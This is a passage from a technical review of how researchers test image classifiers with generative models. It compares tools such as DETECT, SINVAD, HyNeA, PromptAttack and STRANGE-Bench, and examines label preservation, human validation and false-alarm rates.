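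The step that separates relevant from spurious features depends on the channels being independent, but they are only partly independent. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 0.75 for how well StyleGAN's channels separate features, compared with 0.54 for the latent space that most earlier searches used. When a channel that changes the glasses also slightly alters the shading or the eyebrows, they treat the channel as relevant and ignore the side effect.

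Two classifiers tested with DETECT had almost the same accuracy at recognizing glasses. A ResNet-50 with all its layers trained on faces scored 99.70%. SWAG, a vision transformer with only its final layers trained on faces, scored 99.17%. DETECT found 68 relevant channels and 36 spurious ones for the ResNet-50, so 65% were relevant. For SWAG, it found 39 relevant channels and 56 spurious ones, so 41% were relevant. The ResNet-50's spurious features included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing. SWAG responded more to face width, lighting and exposure.

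SWAG's 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels add up to 95, but only 60 different channels were involved, so at least 35 must appear in both groups. These channels evidently changed the glasses on some faces and something else on others. Counting altered images instead avoids this overlap and gives a clearer contrast. By that count, 79% of the ResNet-50's influential changes affected the glasses, compared with 33% of SWAG's.

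No standard transformation changes eyebrow height, frame style or clothing. But when DETECT tested a car detector, the features it found included colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast, which a hand-designed test could have found in seconds. A brightness test would probably also reveal some of SWAG's dependence on lighting and exposure. So even a search that can vary thousands of features finds some faults that simpler tests already cover.

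Chen and colleagues did not compare DETECT with hand-designed tests. Among other methods, they compared it with Mimicry, another StyleGAN search, which mixes the latent vectors of images from different classes. On glasses, DETECT took 1.3 seconds per test while Mimicry took 97, and DETECT changed the pixels about a third as much. A simplified version of DETECT was also faster on cars, but Mimicry got closer there to the point where the detector's answer switches. DETECT owes much of its speed to gradients. When it estimated each channel's effect without them, choosing channels took 140 seconds instead of six, and those channels lowered the classifier's score far less.

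The other comparison was with SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the pixels that influenced each answer and sorts the maps into groups. For the glasses classifier, most of the maps highlighted the area around the eyes. These maps don't show whether the classifier responded to the glasses or the eyebrows above them. DETECT can distinguish the two because it changes one and leaves the other alone.

Chen and colleagues also tried to fix the ResNet-50 by retraining its last layer on a mixture of 80% original and 20% generated faces. Its accuracy on unseen generated tests rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 99.7%. To apply the same-fix criterion, they would also have had to retrain a second copy on faces with altered brightness, contrast and colour. If that copy had also reached 100% on the generated tests, those tests would have exposed little new.

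### What a fair comparison would need

Published comparisons mostly count failures. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) ran four tools on 1,000 correctly classified images from each of three collections. One tool, DeepHunter, applies hand-written changes such as rotation and brightness, while another, SINVAD, searches the latent space of a VAE. On handwritten digits, SINVAD found a failure for 89% of the images and DeepHunter for 71%. On small colour photographs, SINVAD found one for 52% and DeepHunter for 72%. On ImageNet, SINVAD reached 100% and DeepHunter 34%, but SINVAD's VAE failed on large photographs and produced useless images, some of them plain black, which still counted as failures.

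The tools also had different budgets, because each ran at its default settings and produced as many tests as it normally would. On ImageNet, DeepHunter took 18 minutes per image and SINVAD took nine. The other two tools, DeepFault and AdvGAN, change pixels. AdvGAN uses a generator to produce the changes, but it adds them to an existing photograph, so its results provide little evidence about searching a learned distribution.

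Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, matched the budgets more carefully, giving each tool the same 100 seeds and the same number of tests, and averaging the results over ten runs. Their own tool, LATTE, moves an image's latent code part of the way towards that of an image from another class. On VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, LATTE found 6,137 failures on average, compared with 5,614 for Mimicry and 942 for SINVAD. But all three tools use generators, so these results don't compare generative search with hand-designed tests, and the reported times leave out the time spent training the generators. Duan and colleagues also count any change in the classifier's answer as a failure, although an image that moves towards another class may end up belonging to it.

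A better comparison could use a method from their separate experiment with pairs of classifiers, in which they drew the same number of failures at random from each tool and counted how many different pairs of classes the classifiers had confused. This stops a tool from looking more varied just because it produces more failures. Counting confused pairs is still a poor substitute for counting faults, since a classifier could mistake palaces for castles because of the sky, the windows or the colour of the stone.

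*GIST* (2023) compares test sets by the types of fault they reveal. In one example with the language model RoBERTa, two test sets made for two separately trained copies of another model differed by eight fault types. If repeating a procedure can change the result that much, single runs of a generator search and a hand-designed test could easily seem to find different faults by chance. To show that the methods find different faults, the difference between them has to be larger than the difference between repeated runs of each.

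A fair comparison would use classifiers whose faults somebody else had chosen, plus a few ordinary ones as controls. The people looking at the results should not know which faults are present. Each method would get the same computing time and human time. Dunn's search takes roughly 100 steps per test and runs the classifier at every step, so 200 tests use about 20,000 runs. With that many runs, a hand-designed test could try 100 altered versions of each of 200 photographs, and more if the generator's computing time were also counted.

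Human time matters just as much. Somebody has to work out what the generated pairs have in common, whereas a hand-designed test needs more thought beforehand and less afterwards. Leclerc and colleagues took less than a day to test their suspicion about coffee in mugs, and somebody could look through several hundred generated pairs in a day. Training the generator should count too, unless the tester can use an existing one, as Dunn and colleagues did.

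For ordinary classifiers, whose faults aren't known in advance, researchers could compare the two methods by retraining the classifier on the failures each one finds. Suppose each method finds 500 failures, and people remove the ones with wrong labels. The researchers retrain one copy of the classifier on the hand-designed failures and another on the generated ones, then test both copies on new failures that each method finds in the original classifier. If each copy improves only on the kind of failure it was trained on, the two methods have found different faults. If the copy trained on hand-designed failures also gets most of the generated images right, the generator has mostly produced new examples of faults that the hand-designed tests had already found.

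## Whether a reported failure is a genuine mistake

The more freely a search can change an image, the less certain it is that the label the tester assumed is still correct, so some of the failures it reports are false alarms. For example, a method that can add clouds above a palace can also turn the palace into a castle, which makes "palace" the wrong label.

### Three kinds of reported failure

Some reported failures are invalid images, which people do not recognise as belonging to the task, such as a scribble given to a digit classifier. Others are valid images whose class has changed, such as a 5 that has become a clear 1. The rest are genuine mistakes, where the image still shows its original class but the classifier gives a different answer.

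Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. The classifier still assigns a label to every invalid image. For example, a network trained on animals will label a picture of a car as an animal, which is not evidence of a fault.

The search makes changes of class more likely because it rewards any change that lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label. Turning a 5 into a real 1 lowers that confidence for every competent classifier. Suppose a search makes 1,000 altered images, and 100 of them now show a different class. The classifier recognises the new class in all 100, but they are reported as failures because its answers don't match the original labels. If the classifier also gets 100 of the other 900 wrong, half of the 200 reported failures are genuine. If a better classifier gets only 10 of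 the 900 wrong, the genuine share falls to 10 in 110, or 9%.

So false alarms become more common as classifiers improve. The search also has to make larger changes before a robust classifier fails, which puts more labels in doubt. Riccio and Tonella saw a similar effect in an earlier experiment, where failing images were more likely to be invalid if the classifier was good.

### The human checks behind the BigGAN search

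In their 2020 experiments, Dunn and colleagues had five people judge each image and used the majority answer. Judges first saw the unaltered image and said whether it showed the intended class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. Those who did not know the class could open a web image search. Judges who accepted the unaltered image then saw the altered one beside it and answered the same question.

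The judges rejected 28% of the unaltered images (about 53 of 192 for each classifier and group of layers), although the classifier had accepted them all. Some of the rejected images may have shown classes that are hard for an amateur to tell apart. Even so, the 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues overstates the evidence when it cites these experiments to show that the generator consistently produces the intended class.

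Several features of the procedure also tend to raise the label preservation rate, which was around 80%. The researchers had already removed the bad seeds, and anyone who had voted against a seed did not vote on its altered version. Seeing the original alongside the altered version may also have made people more willing to recognise the same object.

The target class also affects whether a test image keeps its original label. The 2020 search picked its target at random, for instance trying to make the classifier call a Pomeranian a red king crab, and a small change is unlikely to turn a dog into a crab. The experiment with deliberate faults used pairs of similar classes, such as wolf and husky or palace and castle. A small change could turn an image of one into an image of the other, so fewer than 80% of those tests may have kept their label.

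A tester can make the labels more reliable by allowing only smaller changes, but the search then misses failures that need larger ones. Dunn and colleagues accept that removing labelling errors completely would require either using changes that cannot alter the class, which would be very restrictive, or having people label every image.

### Automatic filters compared with people

Riccio and Tonella compared five testing tools on three tasks. The tools were DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, the search by Dunn's group (under the name Feature Perturbations), and DeepJanus, which converts a digit into a set of curves and moves their control points. Each tool produced 100 failures starting from a handwritten 5 and 100 from a 5 in a house number. All except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to represent photographs, also produced 20 from a photo of a pizza.

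The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and two of them judged each image. If the two disagreed about whether an image was valid, the researchers discarded it. The table gives the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten 5 | House-number 5 | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
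| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 93% | 9% | – |
| SINVAD | Latent vector | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator activations | 54% | 46% | 100% |

On handwritten digits, the three tools that change pixels or curves kept the label more than 90% of the time, while the two generator searches, which can change an image more freely, kept it only a little more than half the time. On house numbers, people accepted 90% of SINVAD's images as valid, but hardly any still showed a 5. Only about six of its 100 reported failures were confirmed mistakes.

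The other results for house numbers are harder to interpret. DLFuzz makes only slight changes to pixels, yet half of its valid images no longer looked like a 5. These pictures are tiny and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people might have misread many of them even before they were altered. Riccio and Tonella did not ask people to label the unaltered images, which would have shown whether this was the case.

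The pizza results come from very few images. The assessors agreed about only ten of SINVAD's 20 images, accepted six of those as valid, and recognised five as pizzas. The perfect score for Feature Perturbations is encouraging, but with 20 images the true rate could easily be 90%.

Riccio and Tonella also tested whether a program could replace the people. Their two filters, DAIV and SelfOracle, each train a VAE on the classifier's own training data and ask it to rebuild the new image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the filter rejects it. The filters set their thresholds differently:

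- SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on ordinary training images, and chooses a threshold that only 0.01% of such images should exceed.
- DAIV also uses a collection of unrelated images, such as clothes for a digit classifier, and chooses the threshold that best separates the two collections.

The filters accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But a filter that accepted every image would have agreed with people 90% of the time, because people accepted 819 of the 914 images on which they agreed with one another.

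The filters did worst on the kind of images a generator search produces. Neither filter rejected any of the 26 images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations that people rejected. This is understandable, since the generator and the filter were trained on the same kind of data. On ImageNet, the filters' VAEs had learned so many edges and textures that they could rebuild almost any picture, including a meaningless jumble of parts. The filters also rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, most of which people could read, because the backgrounds were no longer completely black.

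Even a perfect validity filter would miss a 5 that had become a 1, because a 1 is a valid digit. Researchers are still working on better filters. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) aim for automatic validation that agrees with human judgement. *Test Input Validation for Vision based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning, in which a program chooses which images people label, to balance accuracy against human effort.

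### One search with three kinds of generator

The tools Riccio and Tonella compared differed in both search and generator, so the comparison could not separate the effects of the two. Maryam and colleagues kept the search the same and changed only the generator, using a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on five tasks. They made 100 seeds for each combination of generator and task and dropped those the classifier got wrong.

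The researchers' genetic algorithm adds random noise, and a step size sets the noise's strength. The algorithm doubles the step after a round without progress and returns to the original step once the images start to improve again. It keeps every latent number within the range seen in training. The researchers tried two starting steps, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of that range. With the larger one, nearly every seed led to a reported failure.

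Two of the 364 participants then judged each image by choosing a class from a list or rejecting the image. For ImageNet, the list contained the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier had most often predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". The table shows how many images at the larger step were reported as failures, how many of those were valid, and how many of the valid ones were genuine mistakes. The percentage is the share of reported failures that were genuine mistakes.

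| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 (36%) | 96 → 67 → 42 (44%) | 87 → 35 → 12 (14%) |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 (12%) | 83 → 30 → 15 (18%) | 95 → 22 → 4 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 39 → 12 → 4 (10%) | 69 → 22 → 5 (7%) | 87 → 54 → 37 (43%) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 (64%) | 85 → 71 → 23 (27%) | 87 → 82 → 46 (53%) |
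| ImageNet pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 (60%) | 99 → 86 → 44 (44%) | 73 → 73 → 63 (86%) |

For teddy bears generated by the GAN, the search reported 85 failures. People agreed that 71 of these images (84%) were valid, but only 23 of the 71 (32%) still showed a teddy bear, so 27% of the reported failures were genuine. For the diffusion model, 94% were valid and 56% of those kept their class, so 53% were genuine. Changes of class caused most of the losses with both generators, and a validity filter would have missed them. Across all 15 combinations, 363 of the 1,104 reported failures were genuine, or about a third.

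Counting reported failures can therefore rank the generators wrongly. On pizzas, the GAN had more reported failures than the diffusion model (99 against 73) but fewer genuine mistakes (44 against 63). On house numbers, the diffusion model had the most reported failures and the fewest genuine ones. The VAE's high percentages for teddy bears and pizzas are also misleading, because the classifier recognised only 14 and 25 of its 100 seeds, respectively.

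The paper overstates the diffusion model's advantage over the GAN on CIFAR-10. It reports up to 32 times as many preserved labels, but the counts are 37 and 5, a difference of 32 and a ratio of about seven.

Maryam and colleagues excluded images if the two assessors disagreed about validity. But they still divided by all the reported failures when calculating yields, so an excluded image lowers the yield just as an invalid one does. For teddy bears, 14 of the GAN's images and five of the diffusion model's were invalid or disputed. Even if all of these really showed teddy bears, the diffusion model would still have the higher yield, at 59% to the GAN's 44%. The same adjustment for pizzas raises the GAN's yield to 58%, well below the diffusion model's 86%.

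The diffusion model's lead on photographs may be due more to its training data than its design. BigGAN and the classifier were both trained on ImageNet. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained on a far larger collection of captioned web images. Maryam and colleagues trained one version of it further on teddy bears and another on pizzas. The model also received a text prompt throughout, which steered the image towards the requested class. On handwritten digits, where training on colour photographs is little help, the diffusion model did worst. The extra data is useful to a tester who only wants good images, but the experiment doesn't show that diffusion models preserve labels better than GANs trained on the same images.

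The GAN's yields also look surprisingly low compared with the 80% that Dunn's group reported for the same generator. Bad seeds could explain part of the gap. Maryam and colleagues' assessors judged only the final images, so an image that had never looked like a teddy bear counted the same as one that had stopped looking like one. Dunn's judges removed bad seeds beforehand. The search methods also differed, and picking a class from a list is a stricter test than accepting a suggested one.

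The larger step did not clearly lower the yield. For the GAN's teddy bears, the yield was 27% at both steps. For the diffusion model, the larger step raised the yield on teddy bears from 45% to 53% but lowered it on pizzas from 92% to 86%. These results are compatible with the link between freedom and label errors, because the step is only a starting size. With the smaller step, the GAN search for teddy bears ran for an average of 98 rounds instead of 26 and could double its step, so it may have ended up just as far from the seed.

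The diffusion model has the better yield but takes much more computing time. With 25 images per round, generating the images for an average search for a misclassified teddy bear takes about 14 seconds with the GAN and over five minutes with the diffusion model. Dividing by the yields gives roughly 50 seconds per genuine mistake for the GAN and ten minutes for the diffusion model. But a person has to look at an average of 3.7 GAN images to find each genuine mistake, compared with 1.9 diffusion images. The better choice therefore depends on whether computing time or people's time is scarcer.

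### Two attempts to raise the yield

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, introduced HyNeA, which leaves the diffusion model itself unchanged and trains a small addition to it for each image:

1. Generate an image of the requested class and check that the classifier recognises it.
2. Copy some of the diffusion model's layers into a side network. Connect the copy to the original through layers whose weights start at zero, so that at first it has no effect.
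3. Feed the classifier's scores into the side network.
4. Compute a loss with two parts: the pixel distance between the new image and the original, and the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class.
5. Calculate how each weight in the side network affects the loss through all the denoising steps, adjust the weights slightly, and generate the image again.
6. Stop when the classifier fails. Start again with a fresh side network for the next image.

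The diffusion model can still make plausible pictures because its weights never change. The gradients also make the search efficient. HyNeA ran the ImageNet classifiers about 17 to 25 times per test on average, compared with 282 to 700 times for the diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues and about 2,500 for Mimicry. Each test took between one and two minutes, at most about half as long as with the other diffusion search.

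People judged that 78.7% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 46.3% for the older diffusion search and 28.7% for Mimicry. But the evidence is thin. Only 20 people gave usable answers, in two groups, and each group saw one image per class from each method, so the results come from 20 images each for HyNeA and Mimicry and four for the older diffusion search. Agreement between the judges was 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was also fairly lenient, since people were asked only whether the class was present somewhere in the picture.

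HyNeA used a newer diffusion model than the older search did, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model. Running both searches on the same model would show how much.

HyNeA also preserves more labels partly because it changes images less. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, its ImageNet images scored 0.74–0.78 against their originals, while Mimicry's scored about 0.2. The pixel distance in HyNeA's loss penalizes moving an object or replacing the background, although making such changes was a main reason for using a generator. This penalty is much looser than the usual limits on pixel perturbations, but it still trades some of the generator's freedom for more reliable labels.

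Latent regularization makes a similar exchange inside the generator. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, applied truncation to StyleGAN2 by moving each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The factor ψ scales how far each of an image's latent numbers is from that number's average. If the average is 0.5 and an image has 2.5, then ψ = 0.6 moves it to 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.7. With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0 every image becomes the average one. Lowering ψ from 1 towards 0 makes an image more typical of its class and usually easier for people to recognise.

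The researchers collected 25 failures for each setting and had two annotators decide whether each image was a valid example of its original class. On handwritten digits, 11 of the 25 were judged valid without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6, and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number of valid images rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at ψ = 0.6, which could easily be chance. On pictures of clothes, 23 were valid without truncation, so there was little room to improve. The gain on digits is probably real, but ψ = 0.6 was the best of several settings, and the gain might be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

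An adaptive version starts at ψ = 1 and lowers it only until the classifier confidently recognises the seed. This keeps seeds that the tester would otherwise discard, which often lie close to the point where the classifier's answer changes. On digits, the adaptive version needed about 11 seeds per confirmed mistake (161 seeds for 15 mistakes), compared with 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. It hardly helped on CIFAR-10.

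At ψ = 0.6, the images also became more alike on all three tasks, so the higher yield may come with fewer of the unusual images that a tester most wants, such as a lemon among leaves.

### How many false alarms a tester can accept

A tester looking for an unknown fault can tolerate many false alarms if someone checks the images. Suppose three genuine examples are enough to make a developer suspicious. If 27% of reported failures are genuine, as with the GAN's teddy bears, 20 reported failures have a 94% chance of including at least three genuine ones. At the diffusion model's 53%, ten reported failures have a 96% chance. Dunn and colleagues are right that 80% is high enough to reveal faults, but much lower rates would also be enough.

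False alarms are more harmful if they follow a pattern. If a search often makes a palace look like a castle by adding battlements, a developer might conclude that the classifier wrongly relies on battlements, when it has correctly recognised a castle. Retraining on unchecked failures is also risky because, at a 27% yield, most of the new training images could have the wrong label.

Measuring a failure rate requires far more accurate labels. Suppose a tester draws images from a generator at random, and 5% of them don't show the requested class. The classifier fails on 2% of the correctly labelled images and recognises what the others really show, so the test counts all of those others as failures. The reported rate is

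0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%,

more than three times the true rate. To keep the error below a tenth of the true rate, or 0.2 percentage points, the tester would need wrong labels on no more than about 0.2% of the images. None of the generator searches that people have checked on a reasonable number of images comes close to this.

A guided search cannot measure a failure rate even with perfect labels, since it keeps changing each image until the classifier fails or the budget runs out. At the larger step, all 85 of the GAN's teddy bear images that the classifier first got right led to a reported failure (100%), and 23 led to a confirmed one (27%). Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the classifier would fail on teddy bears in use. Comparing two classifiers by such figures can be unfair to the more robust one, because the search has to change images more to make it fail and so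 produces more label errors.

With random images, people can correct the reported failure rate by labelling only a sample. In the example, 10,000 images would give 690 reported failures, of which 190 would be genuine. If people checked a random 200 of the 690, they would find about 28% genuine, and the tester could estimate the true failure rate at between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%. People should also check some of the images on which the classifier agreed with the requested label. The classifiers tested by Dunn and colleagues accepted every BigGAN image that the judges rejected, so checking only disagreements would miss all of those mistakes.

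## Whether unlikely combinations can be produced on request

The search by Dunn and colleagues added leaves to only 11% of its lemons, probably because BigGAN rarely draws the two together. With a text-to-image generator, a tester can ask for a lemon among leaves. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) write in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that a generated picture can show any object on any background, and they give ChatGPT's picture of a dolphin on the moon as an example. Other generators have failed at such requests, as with the ducks that nearly always came with water.

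Testing by request uses a hand-designed list of combinations and a learned image generator. The list contains only what somebody thought of, as a list of rotations and blurs does. But nobody has to program a snowy forest or build a 3D model of a minivan, because the generator has learned to render them. The generator also fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the light or the exact shape of the object, so each request adds some variation that nobody listed.

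### PromptAttack

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, an early tool of this kind. The tester lists a few dimensions, such as colour, background and type of car, and the possible values of each. A program inserts each combination into a sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates several images from it. The program ranks the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in the right class. Using the median keeps a few badly drawn images from distorting the ranking, but it can hide a fault that affects only a minority of the images.

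The number of combinations grows quickly, so PromptAttack can test a selection. Five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car make 100 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values. This selection could still miss a fault that needs three particular values at once, which the tester can guard against by covering every triple instead.

To check that naming the combinations makes a difference, Metzen's group generated 40,000 images from a prompt that asked only for a car, and another 40,000 from prompts that named each of the 100 combinations equally often. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to identify what each image showed. When the prompts named the combinations, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the images, compared with 1% if all were equally common. With the plain prompt, at least one combination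 made up less than 0.01%, so a tester would need more than 10,000 images on average to see it once. About 89% of the images from the detailed prompts showed the requested combination. But none of these cars was very strange, so the result is little evidence of whether a generator can produce much stranger combinations, such as dolphins on the moon.

The researchers also checked whether PromptAttack could recover known errors. They built a classifier from CLIP that told cars from trucks by comparing each picture with a phrase for each class. Then they planted an error by adding phrases for attributes such as a red car, a car in a forest and a van, and made the classifier tend to answer "truck" when a picture matched all of them. They did this for 20 combinations and looked at where PromptAttack ranked the planted one among the 100 combinations. Using 16 images per combination gave a ranking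 close to the best they achieved with any number. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than the two later versions they tried, apparently because it followed the prompts more faithfully. Cutting the denoising to five steps made the pictures visibly worse but hardly affected the ranking.

This test is easier than real use because every planted error was on the tester's list and was defined by phrases that closely resembled the prompts. The test is good evidence that PromptAttack can find a fault among combinations someone has listed, which is all it was designed to do.

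To test ImageNet classifiers, Metzen and colleagues asked for images of minivans that varied in viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. This gave 18,720 combinations, of which they tested 1,230, enough to cover every triple of values. The combination most often mistaken for a snowplow was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of these images as snowplows, and the newer ConvNeXt-B only 1%. Metzen and colleagues note that ConvNeXt-B's success suggests the images did show minivans.

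Another network, ViT-B/16, got 300 of 1,000 such images wrong, although none of the changes caused an error on its own. Their explanation is plausible: snowplows are often orange and often stand in snow, and a view from behind hides the plow.

They also picked 16 web photographs that matched the description. The classifiers mistook between six and eight of them for snowplows, so the fault also occurs with real photographs. But ConvNeXt-B got six of the 16 wrong after failing on only 1% of the generated images. Sixteen hand-picked photographs are too few to measure a failure rate, but chance can hardly explain a difference that large. For this classifier, the generated images seem to have made the fault look much smaller than it was.

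In the most troubling result, one classifier labelled people as apes in up to 25% of the images from some prompts, including prompts for old African men with long hair. The researchers knew to look for this because Google's photo app had made the same kind of mistake in 2015. Hand-designed lists can make good use of such past incidents but also depend on them.

### Written requirements as prompts

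Later tools take their combinations from written requirements. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses rules of the form "if the image has these features, the network shall give this output". One rule, based on Virginia's driving code, forbids a driving network to accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The tool uses the rule's condition as the prompt for the generative model and checks the network's answer against the required output. Because the rule only forbids acceleration, the tester doesn't need to know exactly how hard the car should brake.

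Prompts alone did not work well for driving scenes, because FLUX drew cars driving in the opposite direction and shifted the camera's viewpoint. The researchers therefore trained a small addition to FLUX for each requirement, using the training images that already met it. For digits and faces, they chose pairs of features that occur together in fewer than 1% of images, such as glasses and a hat. The method lets a tester turn a rare combination into a thousand test images, but it cannot produce a combination that nobody has photographed, because it needs some real examples.

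Across 19 requirements, separate classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated images met the condition. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19. The paper reports false positive rates below 11.5%, measured as a share of all tests, including those that passed. A developer looking through the failures needs to know what share of them are false alarms, which can be much higher. For example, one rule required the network to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was close ahead. The researchers inspected 30 of the failures reported for this rule, and all 30 were false alarms because every image had a vehicle close ahead. The rule's false positive rate was still 11.3% because most of the tests had passed.

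FLUX had apparently not learned how near "within 10 metres" is. The researchers removed the training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and retrained the addition. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and it was also a false alarm. So the generator had caused nearly all the failures for this rule.

Other failures may have depended on a trait that FLUX varied even though no prompt mentioned it. The rules about glasses mentioned hair and hats, but when Mozumder and colleagues compared the failing faces with the passing ones, they suspected that the person's gender also mattered.

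*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list grow during testing. The user supplies images on which the network already obeys a rule, and a tree of concepts that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, with particular colours below it. A diffusion model changes one concept at a time. A vision-language model then looks for features that the failing images share, and can report ones that are not in the tree. For the driving rule, teal vehicles consistently caused failures although the user had not listed teal. This is a modest discovery, since the user had already listed colour and several other colours. In Mars rover images, adding a dust storm, which the available data did not contain, made a network miss big rocks.

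A program can also name the combinations to generate. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent tools to write a prompt, generate images from it and read the classifier's confidence. An agent can try far more ideas than a person would, but only those it can put into words. Weissl and colleagues object more generally that changing the prompt gives limited control over the resulting image.

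### Measuring how unusual a pairing is

None of these tools measures how unlikely a combination is, so a tester cannot tell whether classifiers get worse as combinations get stranger. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, STRANGE-Bench, which contains 5,523 generated scenes of everyday objects. The scenes range from familiar groups to objects that never appear together in COCO, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object.

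They measure how typical a pair is by its normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / (−log p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of images that contain object i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both objects. The numerator compares how often the objects appear together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log p(i, j) keeps the result between −1 and 1, so rare and common objects can be compared.

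Suppose that out of 100,000 photographs, 200 contain a toaster, 1,500 a microwave, and 100 both. By chance, only 0.002 × 0.015 × 100,000 = 3 photographs would contain both. The ratio is 100/3 = 33.3, and

NPMI = ln 33.3 / (−ln 0.001) = 3.51 / 6.91 = 0.51.

If 12,000 photographs contain a car and only four of them also contain a toaster, where chance would give 24, the NPMI is −0.18. NPMI is undefined for a pair that never occurs, because the formula would require the logarithm of zero, but it approaches −1 as a pair becomes rarer.

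The measure agrees well with human judgment. When five people rated how often 200 pairs of objects occur together in real scenes, their combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with NPMI. But "never" means only that a pair does not appear together in COCO's training photographs. Objects365, a larger collection, contains nearly two-thirds of the pairs in the benchmark's most extreme set.

### The five stages

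Gairola's team wanted generated scenes because photographs run out. About 16% of the possible pairs of classes never occur together in COCO's training photographs, and 49% never do in its much smaller validation set. A program produces each scene as follows:

1. Choose one main object, the anchor, and up to five neighbours. In a usual scene, the pairs should have an NPMI of at least 0.1. In an unusual scene, they should have an NPMI of −0.1 or less, or never occur together in COCO.
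2. Ask a small language model to plan where the objects go and to write a caption that names them all. The caption requests a simple scene with every object fully visible.
3. Give the caption to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Another network, SAM3, looks for each requested object and outlines it. If one is missing, generate the image again, up to three times in all.
4. Run the detector Grounding DINO, and reject the scene if it finds an object that nobody requested or two of one that somebody did.
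5. Look for unrequested objects again with SAM3 and a third network, and either drop the scene or leave that area out of the scoring. Drop scenes that still lack an object, then cut the usual and unusual sets to the same size.

Stable Diffusion usually drew what the caption named. SAM3 found 89.5% of the requested objects in the first image and 95.9% within three attempts. Stable Diffusion had more trouble leaving out objects the caption didn't name. The check in stage 4 kept 85.0% of the images of a single object but only 51.0% of those showing an object with four others. These rates combine usual and unusual scenes, so much of the drop may come from the number of objects rather than from how unusual the combination was.

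Of the 12,375 planned scenes, 44.6% entered the benchmark. Another 1,048 passed every check and were dropped only to make the sets equal, so about 53% were usable. A tester can therefore use this generator to produce unlikely combinations of everyday objects on request, but should expect to discard nearly half of the scenes.

### What the unusual company does to recognition

Gairola's team first measured the effect on COCO's validation photographs. For each anchor, they counted the top 20% of possible neighbours by NPMI as typical and the bottom 20% as atypical. They then compared photographs that contained only one of the two kinds.

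All the models did worse when an object appeared with others it is not usually seen with. Among the detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise, the gap was 5.4 percentage points for the larger version of Co-DINO, 9.5 for the smaller version and 6.3 for Grounding DINO. Among the models that only list what is in the picture, the gap was 8.6 points for DINOv3 with a simple classifier on top, 9.5 for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on more images. Scoring differs between types of model, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

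On the generated scenes, the gap usually grew with the number of unusual neighbours. The table gives each model's score on usual scenes, then on unusual ones. The DINOv3 version used here had all its layers trained on COCO, and Co-DINO is the smaller version.

| Neighbours | DINOv3 | Co-DINO | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only the background differs) | 91.3 / 92.0 | 90.8 / 87.9 | 94.9 / 95.0 |
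| One | 91.0 / 79.2 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 95.0 / 94.4 |
| Two | 89.2 / 64.2 | 87.3 / 79.0 | 93.3 / 89.7 |
| Three | 88.3 / 54.0 | 86.9 / 78.4 | 92.4 / 88.2 |
| Four | 88.6 / 48.0 | 85.5 / 77.3 | 90.9 / 87.2 |

DINOv3 lost about 40 points when an object had four unusual neighbours, but four usual neighbours hardly affected it. CLIP and OpenCLIP also got steadily worse. The two detectors levelled off after two neighbours. LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts images, had smaller gaps that did not grow.

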